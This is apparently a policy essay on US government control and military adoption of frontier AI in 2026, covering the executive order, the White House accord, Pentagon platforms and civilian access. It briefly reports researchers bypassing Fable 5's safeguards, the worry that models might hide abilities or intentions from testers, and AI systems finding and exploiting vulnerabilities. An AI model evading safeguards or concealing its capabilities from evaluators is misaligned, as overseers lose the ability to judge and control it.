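Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed the executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. Officials also work with the developer to choose who gets early access.

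Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one draft of the order proposed 90 days of access, and that an earlier draft would have made the review compulsory. Under the final version, a lab could decline to take part without breaking any rule.

In an early test of government control over releases, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month. About 20 government-approved companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had raised the concerns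 behind the request.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this process "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, developers and the people who defend computer systems. It described the preview as the best route to a broad release within weeks. No law required OpenAI to accept the process, but Anthropic had lost two products because of a single letter two weeks earlier, and Mondaq describes the framework as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A company in that position may well decide that waiting is quicker than arguing.

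CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to describe its contents. The administration had still not published the framework in September. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release it. They warned that the process included power to deny or restrict public access, and that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantaged smaller labs. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what a lab gives up by joining or what happens if it later ignores an official's advice.

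### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

The accord commits the companies to four layers of checks:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
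- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The commitments quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* give the government no vote on a release and no right to see the auditors' reports. *AI 2027* puts officials on the committee that decides whether OpenBrain may keep using a model, while the accord leaves that decision to the company and its board.

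The accord covers the period before release, because monitoring begins during training. That could help against some of the dangers of internal deployment, if the companies carry it out properly. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could choose a lenient evaluator. The agreement is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories accepted, however, that it might later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

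On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, so the official term now covers both ordinary AI and systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. It is a task force that coordinates policy and, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, will not work as a research laboratory. Reports about its charter do not describe any power over releases.

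The White House has not published details about the force. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as threats from biological weapons. It also covers whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. The three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and Hegseth is a member.

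The force has 120 days to report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The report is due around 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. It will include recommendations on the government's role in AI, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reported that the force is also expected to look for improvements that agencies could make with their existing powers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Most of the 2026 measures share this weakness, since a president can easily revoke an executive order or dissolve a task force.

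### Secrecy and the cryptography request

The government can classify information, which limits it to people with security clearances. The executive order on classification allows this only for information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. A defence contract can bring a lab's work under those rules. Research that a company funds itself is mostly outside them, with exceptions such as nuclear weapons data and patent applications under secrecy orders.

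The limits of that power became important late in 2026, when researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, working independently on unreleased models, discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods that keep internet traffic secure. They told the government. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in current use. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reported that the NSA and two other agencies said recent advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. Some other companies learned more than the public did. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare confirmed a briefing and added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet."

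The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted the companies to do this work only in tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the NSA, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or exact dates. They were also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find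 cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the news agency AFP took this as apparent confirmation that testing continued. The NSA did not immediately answer AFP's questions.

The companies seem to have accepted part of the NSA's request, since fewer people now have access to the findings, while resisting a halt. Outsiders know of the request only through press reports, so its exact terms are uncertain, but no one has reported that it was an order. The earlier interventions, the Fable 5 order and the GPT-5.6 preview, dealt with models that customers were using or about to use, whereas the NSA's request concerned research inside the labs with models that nobody outside had.

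### Could the government buy its way in?

Shares give a government influence through company law, and how much depends on the votes and other rights attached to them. In June 2026, public shareholdings in AI companies had some support across party lines, and Senator Bernie Sanders had a plan for them. A small holding, like the 5 per cent that OpenAI had reportedly discussed, could give the public a share of the profits without giving officials any control over the company's models.

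A large stake in a company can bring a government little control. The US government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but it got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The leading AI labs would be even harder to control by buying ordinary shares, because a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of Anthropic's directors. A government that bought a large part of either company might still be unable to replace the people who decide on releases.

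A small shareholding can also give a government a lot of control if it carries special rights. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a "golden share", a single share with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in a lab could in principle include a veto over releases. To force a release, though, the government would need to direct the lab's management, which usually means controlling the board.

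### How do these events compare with Aschenbrenner's forecast?

Some of the early steps in *Situational Awareness* have happened roughly when Aschenbrenner expected. He predicted that a frightening demonstration would alarm Washington around 2026 or 2027. In April 2026, an early version of Mythos found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, as Tom's Hardware reported. Trump signed the executive order less than two months later. The cryptographic discoveries in December caused more alarm. The head of American intelligence now leads AI policy and told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high."

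The accord also resembles the "voluntary" commitment by which Aschenbrenner said labs would join The Project. But he expected such a commitment to merge the labs, while the accord leaves its signatories as separate, competing companies.

The central steps in the forecast have not happened. No joint venture has formed, Congress has not approved trillions of dollars for one, and the leading researchers have not moved to a secure government site. The Super Intelligence Force is at most a place where officials could begin planning such a project. The Pentagon even went against the forecast by pushing Anthropic, a leading lab, out of defence work instead of drawing it in.

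It is too early to call most of this a failed prediction. Aschenbrenner expected The Project to be running by "late 26/27/28", a period that has only just begun, and the Force's report should arrive near its start. The intelligence explosion he expected by 2028 or 2029, the superintelligence he expected by 2030, and his proposed bargain with other countries are not yet due. The June export order was a poor start on the bargain because it shut out users in Britain and Japan, which he wanted as partners, on the same terms as users in China.

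The biggest difference between Aschenbrenner's forecast and events is where government control began. He expected the government to take charge of superintelligence while companies went on selling less powerful systems. In 2026 the government intervened first in ordinary commercial releases, choosing the early customers for one model and taking another offline. The labs kept most of the control over how they used their own unreleased models.

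## Would a national project put AI to use faster?

A government that controls access to a model still has to get people to use it. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both predict that armed forces will adopt superintelligence within a few years. Organisations adopted most earlier technologies far more slowly, and some researchers expect the same of AI.

### Why new technology spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish four activities that proceed at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion follows as organisations, laws and habits change to suit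 it. A lab can improve its models every few months without making the later steps much faster.

"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. The paper predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, and presents this as a worldview and a median expectation, not as something it can prove.

Narayanan's slide presentation of the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of an AI that passes the bar exam. Lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, so someone still has to build a product that is reliable at the work they do, and then the firm has to change. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor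 and rearranged the building and the work.

Users in safety-critical fields have more reason to wait. A tool that works in most cases may still fail in rare but important ones, and nobody can list all of those in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospital tools for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and to self-driving cars, which took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road, as Prospect recounts. The best evidence that such a tool is safe comes from using it, so careful users start small and expand slowly. Developers also need that experience, and a secret project with few users would give them less of it. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing.

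Counting users can make adoption look further along than it is. According to early figures cited by Narayanan, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that workers produced about a quarter more per hour when using AI. Use has grown since then, but the difference between having a tool and using it for much of one's work also matters for armies.

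In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. The 2025 essay had rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace, but they also criticise people who treat the obstacles as permanent. For example, AI may discover drugs faster while clinical trials still take years, and they ask whether the trials could be made faster too. A national project could be seen as an attempt to speed up similarly slow processes in the armed forces.

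One reply, oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This argument has some merit because a sufficiently capable AI, unlike the electric motors that could not redesign the factory, might do much of the work of fitting itself into an organisation. Whether a national project could deploy AI quickly depends largely on whether that happens.

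### Where the time goes

Before a government agency can rely on a finished model, it has to test the model, buy it, approve it for its networks, connect it to its data and equipment, and retrain its staff. A national project could shorten some of these stages, but its secrecy could lengthen others.

Procurement is the easiest step to shorten. If the government is already a partner in the lab, its agencies don't need to run a new competition or negotiate a price for each model. Officials could agree in advance on the terms for every later version.

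A project could also start testing earlier, because government evaluators could work with a model while the lab was still training it. Officials in a hurry could skip some tests. But more capable models need more checking, especially if they might hide their abilities or intentions. Secrecy would also keep out most of the customers and independent researchers who now find faults after release.

Before software can run on a government network, an official usually has to grant an "authority to operate", a formal judgement that its security risks are acceptable. A project could let one agency accept another's approval instead of repeating the review. But approval would take longer at each new base that was to hold its own copy of the model's weights, because the base would first need the guards, hardware and cleared staff to protect them.

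Integration means connecting the model to the records, sensors and software it needs for a particular job. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained in January 2026 that too much of the Pentagon's data was "stranded" in separate programmes that its own engineers could not see, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth ordered military departments to share data, but such an order doesn't make old databases compatible. A secret project would also have fewer engineers to do this work, because each would need a clearance.

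Commanders can order soldiers to attend training, which gives armed forces an advantage over most companies. But soldiers can't learn to use a model they aren't allowed to see. Units also have to work out which decisions to leave to the AI, who checks its output and what to do when it fails.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these stages could matter. Suppose a military supply agency wants to use a new model to plan deliveries of spare parts. Testing the model takes 2 months, buying it takes 3, approving it for the network takes 3, integrating it takes 18, and retraining staff and reorganising their work takes 10. For simplicity, each stage starts when the one before it ends.

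| Stage (months, invented numbers) | Ordinary process | Buying and approval waived | AI also does the integration | AI also replaces most of the staff's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Procurement | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security approval | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integration | 18 | 18 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Retraining and reorganisation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | **36** | **30** | **13.8** | **4.8** |

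Waiving procurement and security approval altogether saves 6 months out of 36. Using AI to make integration ten times faster saves another 16.2 months, nearly three times as much. Most of the remaining delay comes from people learning new ways to work. To bring the total delay below six months, the AI also has to take over so much of the job that few people need retraining.

Approvals matter more once everything else is fast. Restoring the 6 months of procurement and security approval would raise the final figure from 4.8 months to 10.8. A government with today's AI would therefore gain little from waiving these approvals, but one with superintelligence might see them as its main obstacle. The pressure to drop checks could then be greatest when the systems were most powerful.

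These results depend on integration being the longest step. Integrating a chatbot that staff open in a web browser might take days, and procurement and security approval could account for most of the wait. The example fits AI that plans deliveries, runs equipment or helps to direct a battle.

The fast scenarios are mostly about that second kind of use, so they depend on AI to do the integration. Aschenbrenner expects systems that can take on a job the way a remote worker would. In *AI 2027*, the special economic zones would work much more slowly without a superintelligence directing them. If large teams of people still had to install AI and adapt their work to it, neither timetable would hold, even with the rules waived.

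Current evidence on this is thin. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the Pentagon is testing AI agents on the documents required for an authority to operate. Stanley, the department's AI chief, said AI could do many of the compliance tasks that people now type out by hand. That could shorten the security stage without waiving it. Integration also includes plenty of programming, which engineers can check by running tests, but it is harder to check whether a new division of labour between planners and depots is a good one. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced in the group's first trials of open-ended AI research. If that gap lasts, AI might finish the software in weeks while people still have to handle the reorganisation.

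### Getting ready before the product exists

The Manhattan Project is the most famous case of a state putting a new technology to use quickly. It began slowly, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges, but went from first test to first use in three weeks. Scientists tested the first atomic device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and an American crew dropped a bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.

The military had done a lot of preparation before those three weeks, while the scientists were still working on the bomb. Engineers began modifying B-29 bombers to carry the weapon in late 1943. In December 1944 the air force activated a special unit, the 509th Composite Group, whose crews practised with dummy bombs of the right shape and weight. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima had a different design from the device tested in New Mexico, and the military used it without a full test.

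It could do this because it knew roughly what it would get. The bomb had one purpose, and fewer than 2,000 people served in the unit that would use it. A new AI model can have abilities that its developers discover only after training. Still, successive models take in and produce text in much the same way, so a government can also prepare before the next one arrives, by setting up secure computers, data connections and training courses.

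Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, is a closer comparison because millions of people had to use the product. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in mid-January 2020, within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published. The vaccine then spent most of the year in development and trials. The government launched Warp Speed in May and paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so that supplies would be ready if they did. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December.

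The government took a large financial risk so that steps companies usually take in sequence could happen at the same time. It kept the large trials, and Moderna's alone enrolled about 30,000 volunteers. A national AI project could copy this by paying for data centres, secure networks and integration teams while evaluators were still testing the model. Some of the money would be wasted if the model failed, but officials would not have to use an untested model.

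Distribution went less smoothly. Federal officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then. States, hospitals and pharmacies gave the injections, and many of them had too little money and staff. The federal government could buy doses in advance, but it didn't run most of the places that gave them. A national AI project would have the same problem with power grids, because the federal government doesn't run most of those either.

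### A chatbot for three million people

The United States has no national project, but the Pentagon is the best current test of how fast a government can adopt AI. On 9 December 2025, Hegseth opened GenAI.mil, a general-purpose AI platform, to the department's military and civilian staff. It began with Google's Gemini, could handle sensitive but unclassified information, and was meant for tasks such as research and writing documents (Arroyo 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*).

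Staff took up GenAI.mil quickly. The platform passed one million unique users within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In May the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the department's AI users at 1.5 million, up from about 80,000 a year earlier (Smith, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, 2026). By September the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week, about two-thirds of the department's three million staff (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). A weekly count is better evidence of regular use than a running total, which includes people who tried the platform once.

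It is harder to establish how they use it. In February, users praised the platform for writing memos, making slides and drafting award recommendations, but some doubted that it was a "military force multiplier", according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* (2026). By June, officials were boasting that staff used it to draft reports to Congress, according to Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026). Using it this way can save a lot of time, but most of these people could presumably still do their jobs if GenAI.mil went down for a day.

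Stanley gave one indication of how intensively staff use AI, saying in a sworn statement in June that users on a Pentagon network processed about 1.5 billion words a day (Gungor 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*). If these users were the 1.5 million people in Michael's count, they averaged about 1,000 words each a day, or a few pages, but a small number of very heavy users could be raising that average. Staff had also built more than 100,000 custom agents by July, according to Edwards, though that count doesn't show how many were in regular use.

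### The 30-day deadline

In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Hegseth also told the department's AI office to arrange for vendors' latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release. The ability to meet this schedule became a main criterion for choosing vendors. A "Barrier Removal Board" that met monthly could waive any requirement not set by statute, including rules on testing, contracting and hiring. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

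The 30 days begin when the public gets the model, so the Pentagon was trying to adopt commercial AI very quickly, but most soldiers would still get it after civilians. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to reach soldiers before civilians. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), the strategy was the Pentagon's third of its kind in as little as four years, so earlier attempts to move faster had evidently left much undone.

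The results so far are mixed at best. The Pentagon announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, and in June OpenAI was planning to introduce it in July. On 1 September, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the rollout of ChatGPT and of xAI's Grok, which Hegseth had announced in January. ChatGPT took nearly seven months to go from announcement to rollout. This isn't a direct test of the deadline, since the February announcement concerned a partnership and not a new model, but it suggests that even a chatbot on an existing platform can take much longer than a month to deploy.

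Hegseth had also ordered seven "pace-setting projects", from drone swarms to AI agents for planning campaigns, to hold their first demonstrations within six months. The department missed that July deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They welcome the removal of outdated rules but consider it only half of what is needed. They say the Pentagon still needs evaluators, trained staff and computing infrastructure, and they expect adoption to stay within a few enthusiastic offices if it doesn't get them.

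Testing is the clearest example. In May, after its dispute with Anthropic, the department raised the number of frontier AI vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match. In June, a presidential memorandum again required new models within about a month. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but assigned no office or money to ensure this.

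Kane and Chaudhry argue that skipping tests can eventually slow adoption. If nobody knows where a model fails, soldiers may discover its faults in the field, stop trusting it and work around it. They also warn that operators may trust a fluent answer too much because it comes with exact coordinates. Some of their evidence on reliability comes from a benchmark published in April 2025, which is weak evidence about the models the Pentagon was installing in 2026. Their argument about trust still applies to better models, because soldiers need to know which tasks a model can do.

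The June memorandum may itself slow deployment. According to *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026), it bars companies from altering AI models in military use without prior approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, since a sudden change could disrupt an operation, but a company that updates its models frequently would need approval each time. A national project would probably have more rules of this kind, because more people in government would have a say over the model.

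The shortage of people predates these orders, and a board that meets monthly to waive rules cannot make up for it. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Defense Department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce.

### Eight years of Maven

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System comes much closer to the kind of AI use that the race scenarios describe. It combines satellite images, intelligence and other data to help commanders find targets and choose how to strike them. More than 100,000 personnel used it in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), a twentieth of the number who use GenAI.mil each week. Yet the department depends on Maven far more than on GenAI.mil. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that it had replaced "six, eight,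 ten" older data systems, so if Maven failed, its users might have no older system to return to.

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reported that the Maven system had more than 150 sources of data and that Anthropic's Claude, one of several language models installed on it, had become central to the operations. While planners prepared the attack, Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report cited in *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026).

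How much of the pace was due to AI is uncertain. A spokesman for Central Command, which ran the campaign, told Manson that AI screened the data first so that human analysts could concentrate on further analysis and verification. The number of aircraft and missiles available must also have mattered. By Kane and Chaudhry's figures, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the first day's pace did not last.

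According to Gungor, Stanley credited a different model, telling the court that a government version of Grok had greatly increased efficiency in a campaign that struck 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Stanley was arguing against a lawsuit that threatened the power supply of xAI's data centre, so had a reason to stress Grok's importance. Both models may have contributed, but the published accounts don't separate their effects from each other or from Maven's.

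This is still a serious counterexample to the idea that safety-critical users adopt late, because the military used a language model to help choose targets in a large war only a few years after such models became popular. A hospital that rushed a faulty tool into use might face lawsuits and angry regulators, whereas a command preparing for war has fewer outsiders to satisfy and more to gain from speed. But early use doesn't show that the tool was ready. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, which develops Maven, declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war.

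Claude also had a lot of earlier work to build on. The Pentagon began Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts search drone footage. Google, its first AI contractor, declined to renew the contract after thousands of its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir later took over much of the work. Maven took about eight years to become a system for targeting and managing battles. Claude and Maven together were widely used within about a year, according to A News.

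So the armed forces can put a new model to work quickly once they have connected the data, trained the users and settled how orders pass through the system, but the first version of such a platform takes much longer to build. A national project could deploy superintelligence much faster if it had already built more platforms like Maven, for example in supply, maintenance and cyber defence. If it waited for superintelligence to arrive, it would be relying on AI to do in months what took the Pentagon eight years.

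A platform built to accept different models also makes it easier to switch suppliers. Hegseth's strategy requires systems with parts that the department can replace at the speed of the commercial market. Even so, Claude seemed hard to replace. When the administration gave agencies six months to stop using it, people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that the Pentagon had become heavily dependent on it. One said officials might use government powers to keep it until they had a substitute.

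### Which uses of AI resemble the bomb?

Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, accepts part of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, because both can give a single person enormous responsibility. The American president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, and the heads of a few companies can decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. But unlike a nuclear weapon, a released model does its harm indirectly, when many separate users later put it to malicious ends. Gibbons quotes two other experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world compares to releasing a general-purpose capability that the public can use and improve.

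Using an atomic bomb took a small, specially trained unit and a single order, whereas a general-purpose model becomes valuable through thousands of uses in different places, each with its own data, staff and ways of going wrong. The three weeks between the New Mexico test and Hiroshima are therefore a poor guide to how soon an army could use AI to change its supply system, or a country its economy.

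Supporters of the analogy can fairly reply that some important uses of AI are narrow. Hacking is the use most like the bomb, because a small group of experts can do it from a secure building, with equipment they already have and without the target's cooperation. The National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos against Chinese networks within about two months of an early version demonstrating its capabilities, which is close to the speed assumed in race scenarios.

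Defending against such attacks takes longer because the owners of every vulnerable system have to install the fixes. A national project could therefore give its government new ways to attack within weeks or months, but need years to protect the hospitals, power companies and older military equipment that an enemy might attack in return.

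## Would civilian users be left out?

Firms and households usually adopt a new technology by buying it, trying it on small jobs and complaining when it fails. Their money and complaints help shape the next version. A national project could bypass them by giving its best models to officials, soldiers and its own researchers, while everyone else used older ones. Aschenbrenner doesn't expect this to last and cites nuclear power and Boeing's airliners as precedents, but Situational Awareness leaves out how long civilians waited for either technology.

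### How long civilians waited before

American households waited twelve years for nuclear power after the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed only the government to own fissile material, such as enriched uranium, or the plants that made it. Technical knowledge about reactors was secret from the moment anyone worked it out. In August 1954 Congress passed a new Act that let companies own reactors under licence. The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957, almost three years after the navy sent a nuclear submarine to sea. The government still owned the reactor, which engineers had adapted from a design for an aircraft carrier.

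The American monopoly probably accounts for only part of the delay. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in June 1954, and Britain opened Calder Hall, which also made plutonium for weapons, in October 1956. Both were also state programmes, and both took about a decade, so much of the delay may have come from the engineering. Some civilians benefited much sooner. In August 1946 the government's reactor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee sent its first shipment of radioactive carbon to a cancer hospital in St Louis, which could use the material without having its own reactor.

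Boeing's jets are a weaker precedent, because no law kept jets from the airlines, which were mostly waiting for one that was safe and profitable. The B-47 bomber first flew in December 1947, and Pan Am began carrying passengers on the 707 in October 1958, nearly eleven years later. Boeing built the 707 prototype with its own money and flew it in July 1954. The air force ordered a tanker based on the same work, and in 1955 it allowed Boeing to build airliners alongside the tankers. Britain's Comet had already carried paying passengers from 1952 until a series of crashes grounded it in 1954.

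Satellite navigation is more like a shared AI model, since one system served soldiers and civilians at the same time. The American military launched the first GPS satellite in 1978. The satellites broadcast a precise, encrypted signal for the armed forces and a coarser one that anyone could receive. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilian aircraft free use of the system. From 1990 the Pentagon deliberately added errors to the open signal, so a civilian user's position could be off by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000.

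Civilians had found ways round the errors well before then. The US Coast Guard even broadcast corrections that removed most of the errors. The armed forces also benefited from the civilian market. In the Gulf War of 1991 they had too few military receivers, so many troops used commercial ones, and the Pentagon switched the errors off to help them.

If superintelligence arrived in 2030 and civilians waited as long for it as they did for nuclear power, they would get it in about 2042. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that superintelligence would speed up the engineering, but it would not necessarily shorten a legal monopoly like the one from 1946 to 1954, which ended only when Congress changed the law.

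### The same weights for soldier and accountant

A government can license nuclear reactors and keep the bombs to itself, because most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons generally need about 90 per cent. Airlines can likewise buy airliners such as the 707 without getting bombers such as the B-52, even though the two kinds of aircraft have a lot of engineering in common.

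The civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI model are harder to separate, because the same weights that help an accountant check a company's books can also help a soldier plan supply convoys or look for flaws in a foreign network. If the state locks up the weights because of their military uses, the accountant loses the product too. Someone would have to train a separate civilian model before there was anything to license.

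Labs can partly get around this by selling access to a model that runs on their own servers, with filters on what it will do. Fable 5, for example, is built on the same model as Mythos 5 but does not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic passes those questions to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. This resembles the two GPS signals, except that the public version can match the restricted one at most tasks.

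Users can bypass filters, however. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) conceded that probably no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to bypasses, and that someone will probably find one that works on almost everything. The company aimed to make bypasses narrow or expensive, and to catch the rest by monitoring use. Officials can accept the remaining risk if they regard a model as an ordinary product with some dangerous uses, but may not if they regard it as a weapon.

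A lab can also train a smaller model for the public, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. This keeps the strongest weights out of commercial data centres, but it gives civilian users a model that is worse at ordinary work, such as accounting, as well as at hacking.

### What a late release costs and what it buys

Customers find faults that testers miss. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the company, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon still found a way past them. Users also complained that the safeguards were too broad. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September Anthropic had released new versions of Fable and Mythos to address criticism of their cost, data-sharing terms and excessive refusals. A project with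 a few thousand cleared users would get fewer complaints, nearly all about government work.

Institutions would also have less time to adapt. If diffusion is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a hospital that first gets a strong model in 2035 will still need years to reorganise. Weaker public models would give it some practice in the meantime, which could be quite valuable because connected records and trained staff would still be useful when a better model arrived.

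The public would also know less about what exists. After reports that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' unreleased models, Representative Greg Casar said in November 2026 that Americans deserved to hear from those employees directly (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). Inc. Russia pointed out that outsiders could not judge the scale of the threat because the labs had not disclosed what the models could do. Anyone who pays for access to a public model can test it themselves.

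Delaying public release has benefits when a model is good at hacking. An early version of Mythos could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that the best human experts would struggle to find, and write programs to exploit them, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release to selected organisations, gave them about two months to strengthen their defences before the public got Fable 5. Anthropic also donated $100 million in access credits for the organisations to check their systems, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

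The value of such a head start depends on how quickly defenders use it. In September OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that time was running out to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Early access for the browser's developers is much less useful if users have to wait for the update.

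A national project could offer the same head start to power companies and hospitals, which often need longer than software firms to install fixes. Their need for more time is a reason to delay a release by months, or perhaps a year or two for the slowest defenders, but it is a much weaker reason for Aschenbrenner's open-ended wait until the world is stable.

### Customers pay for the computers

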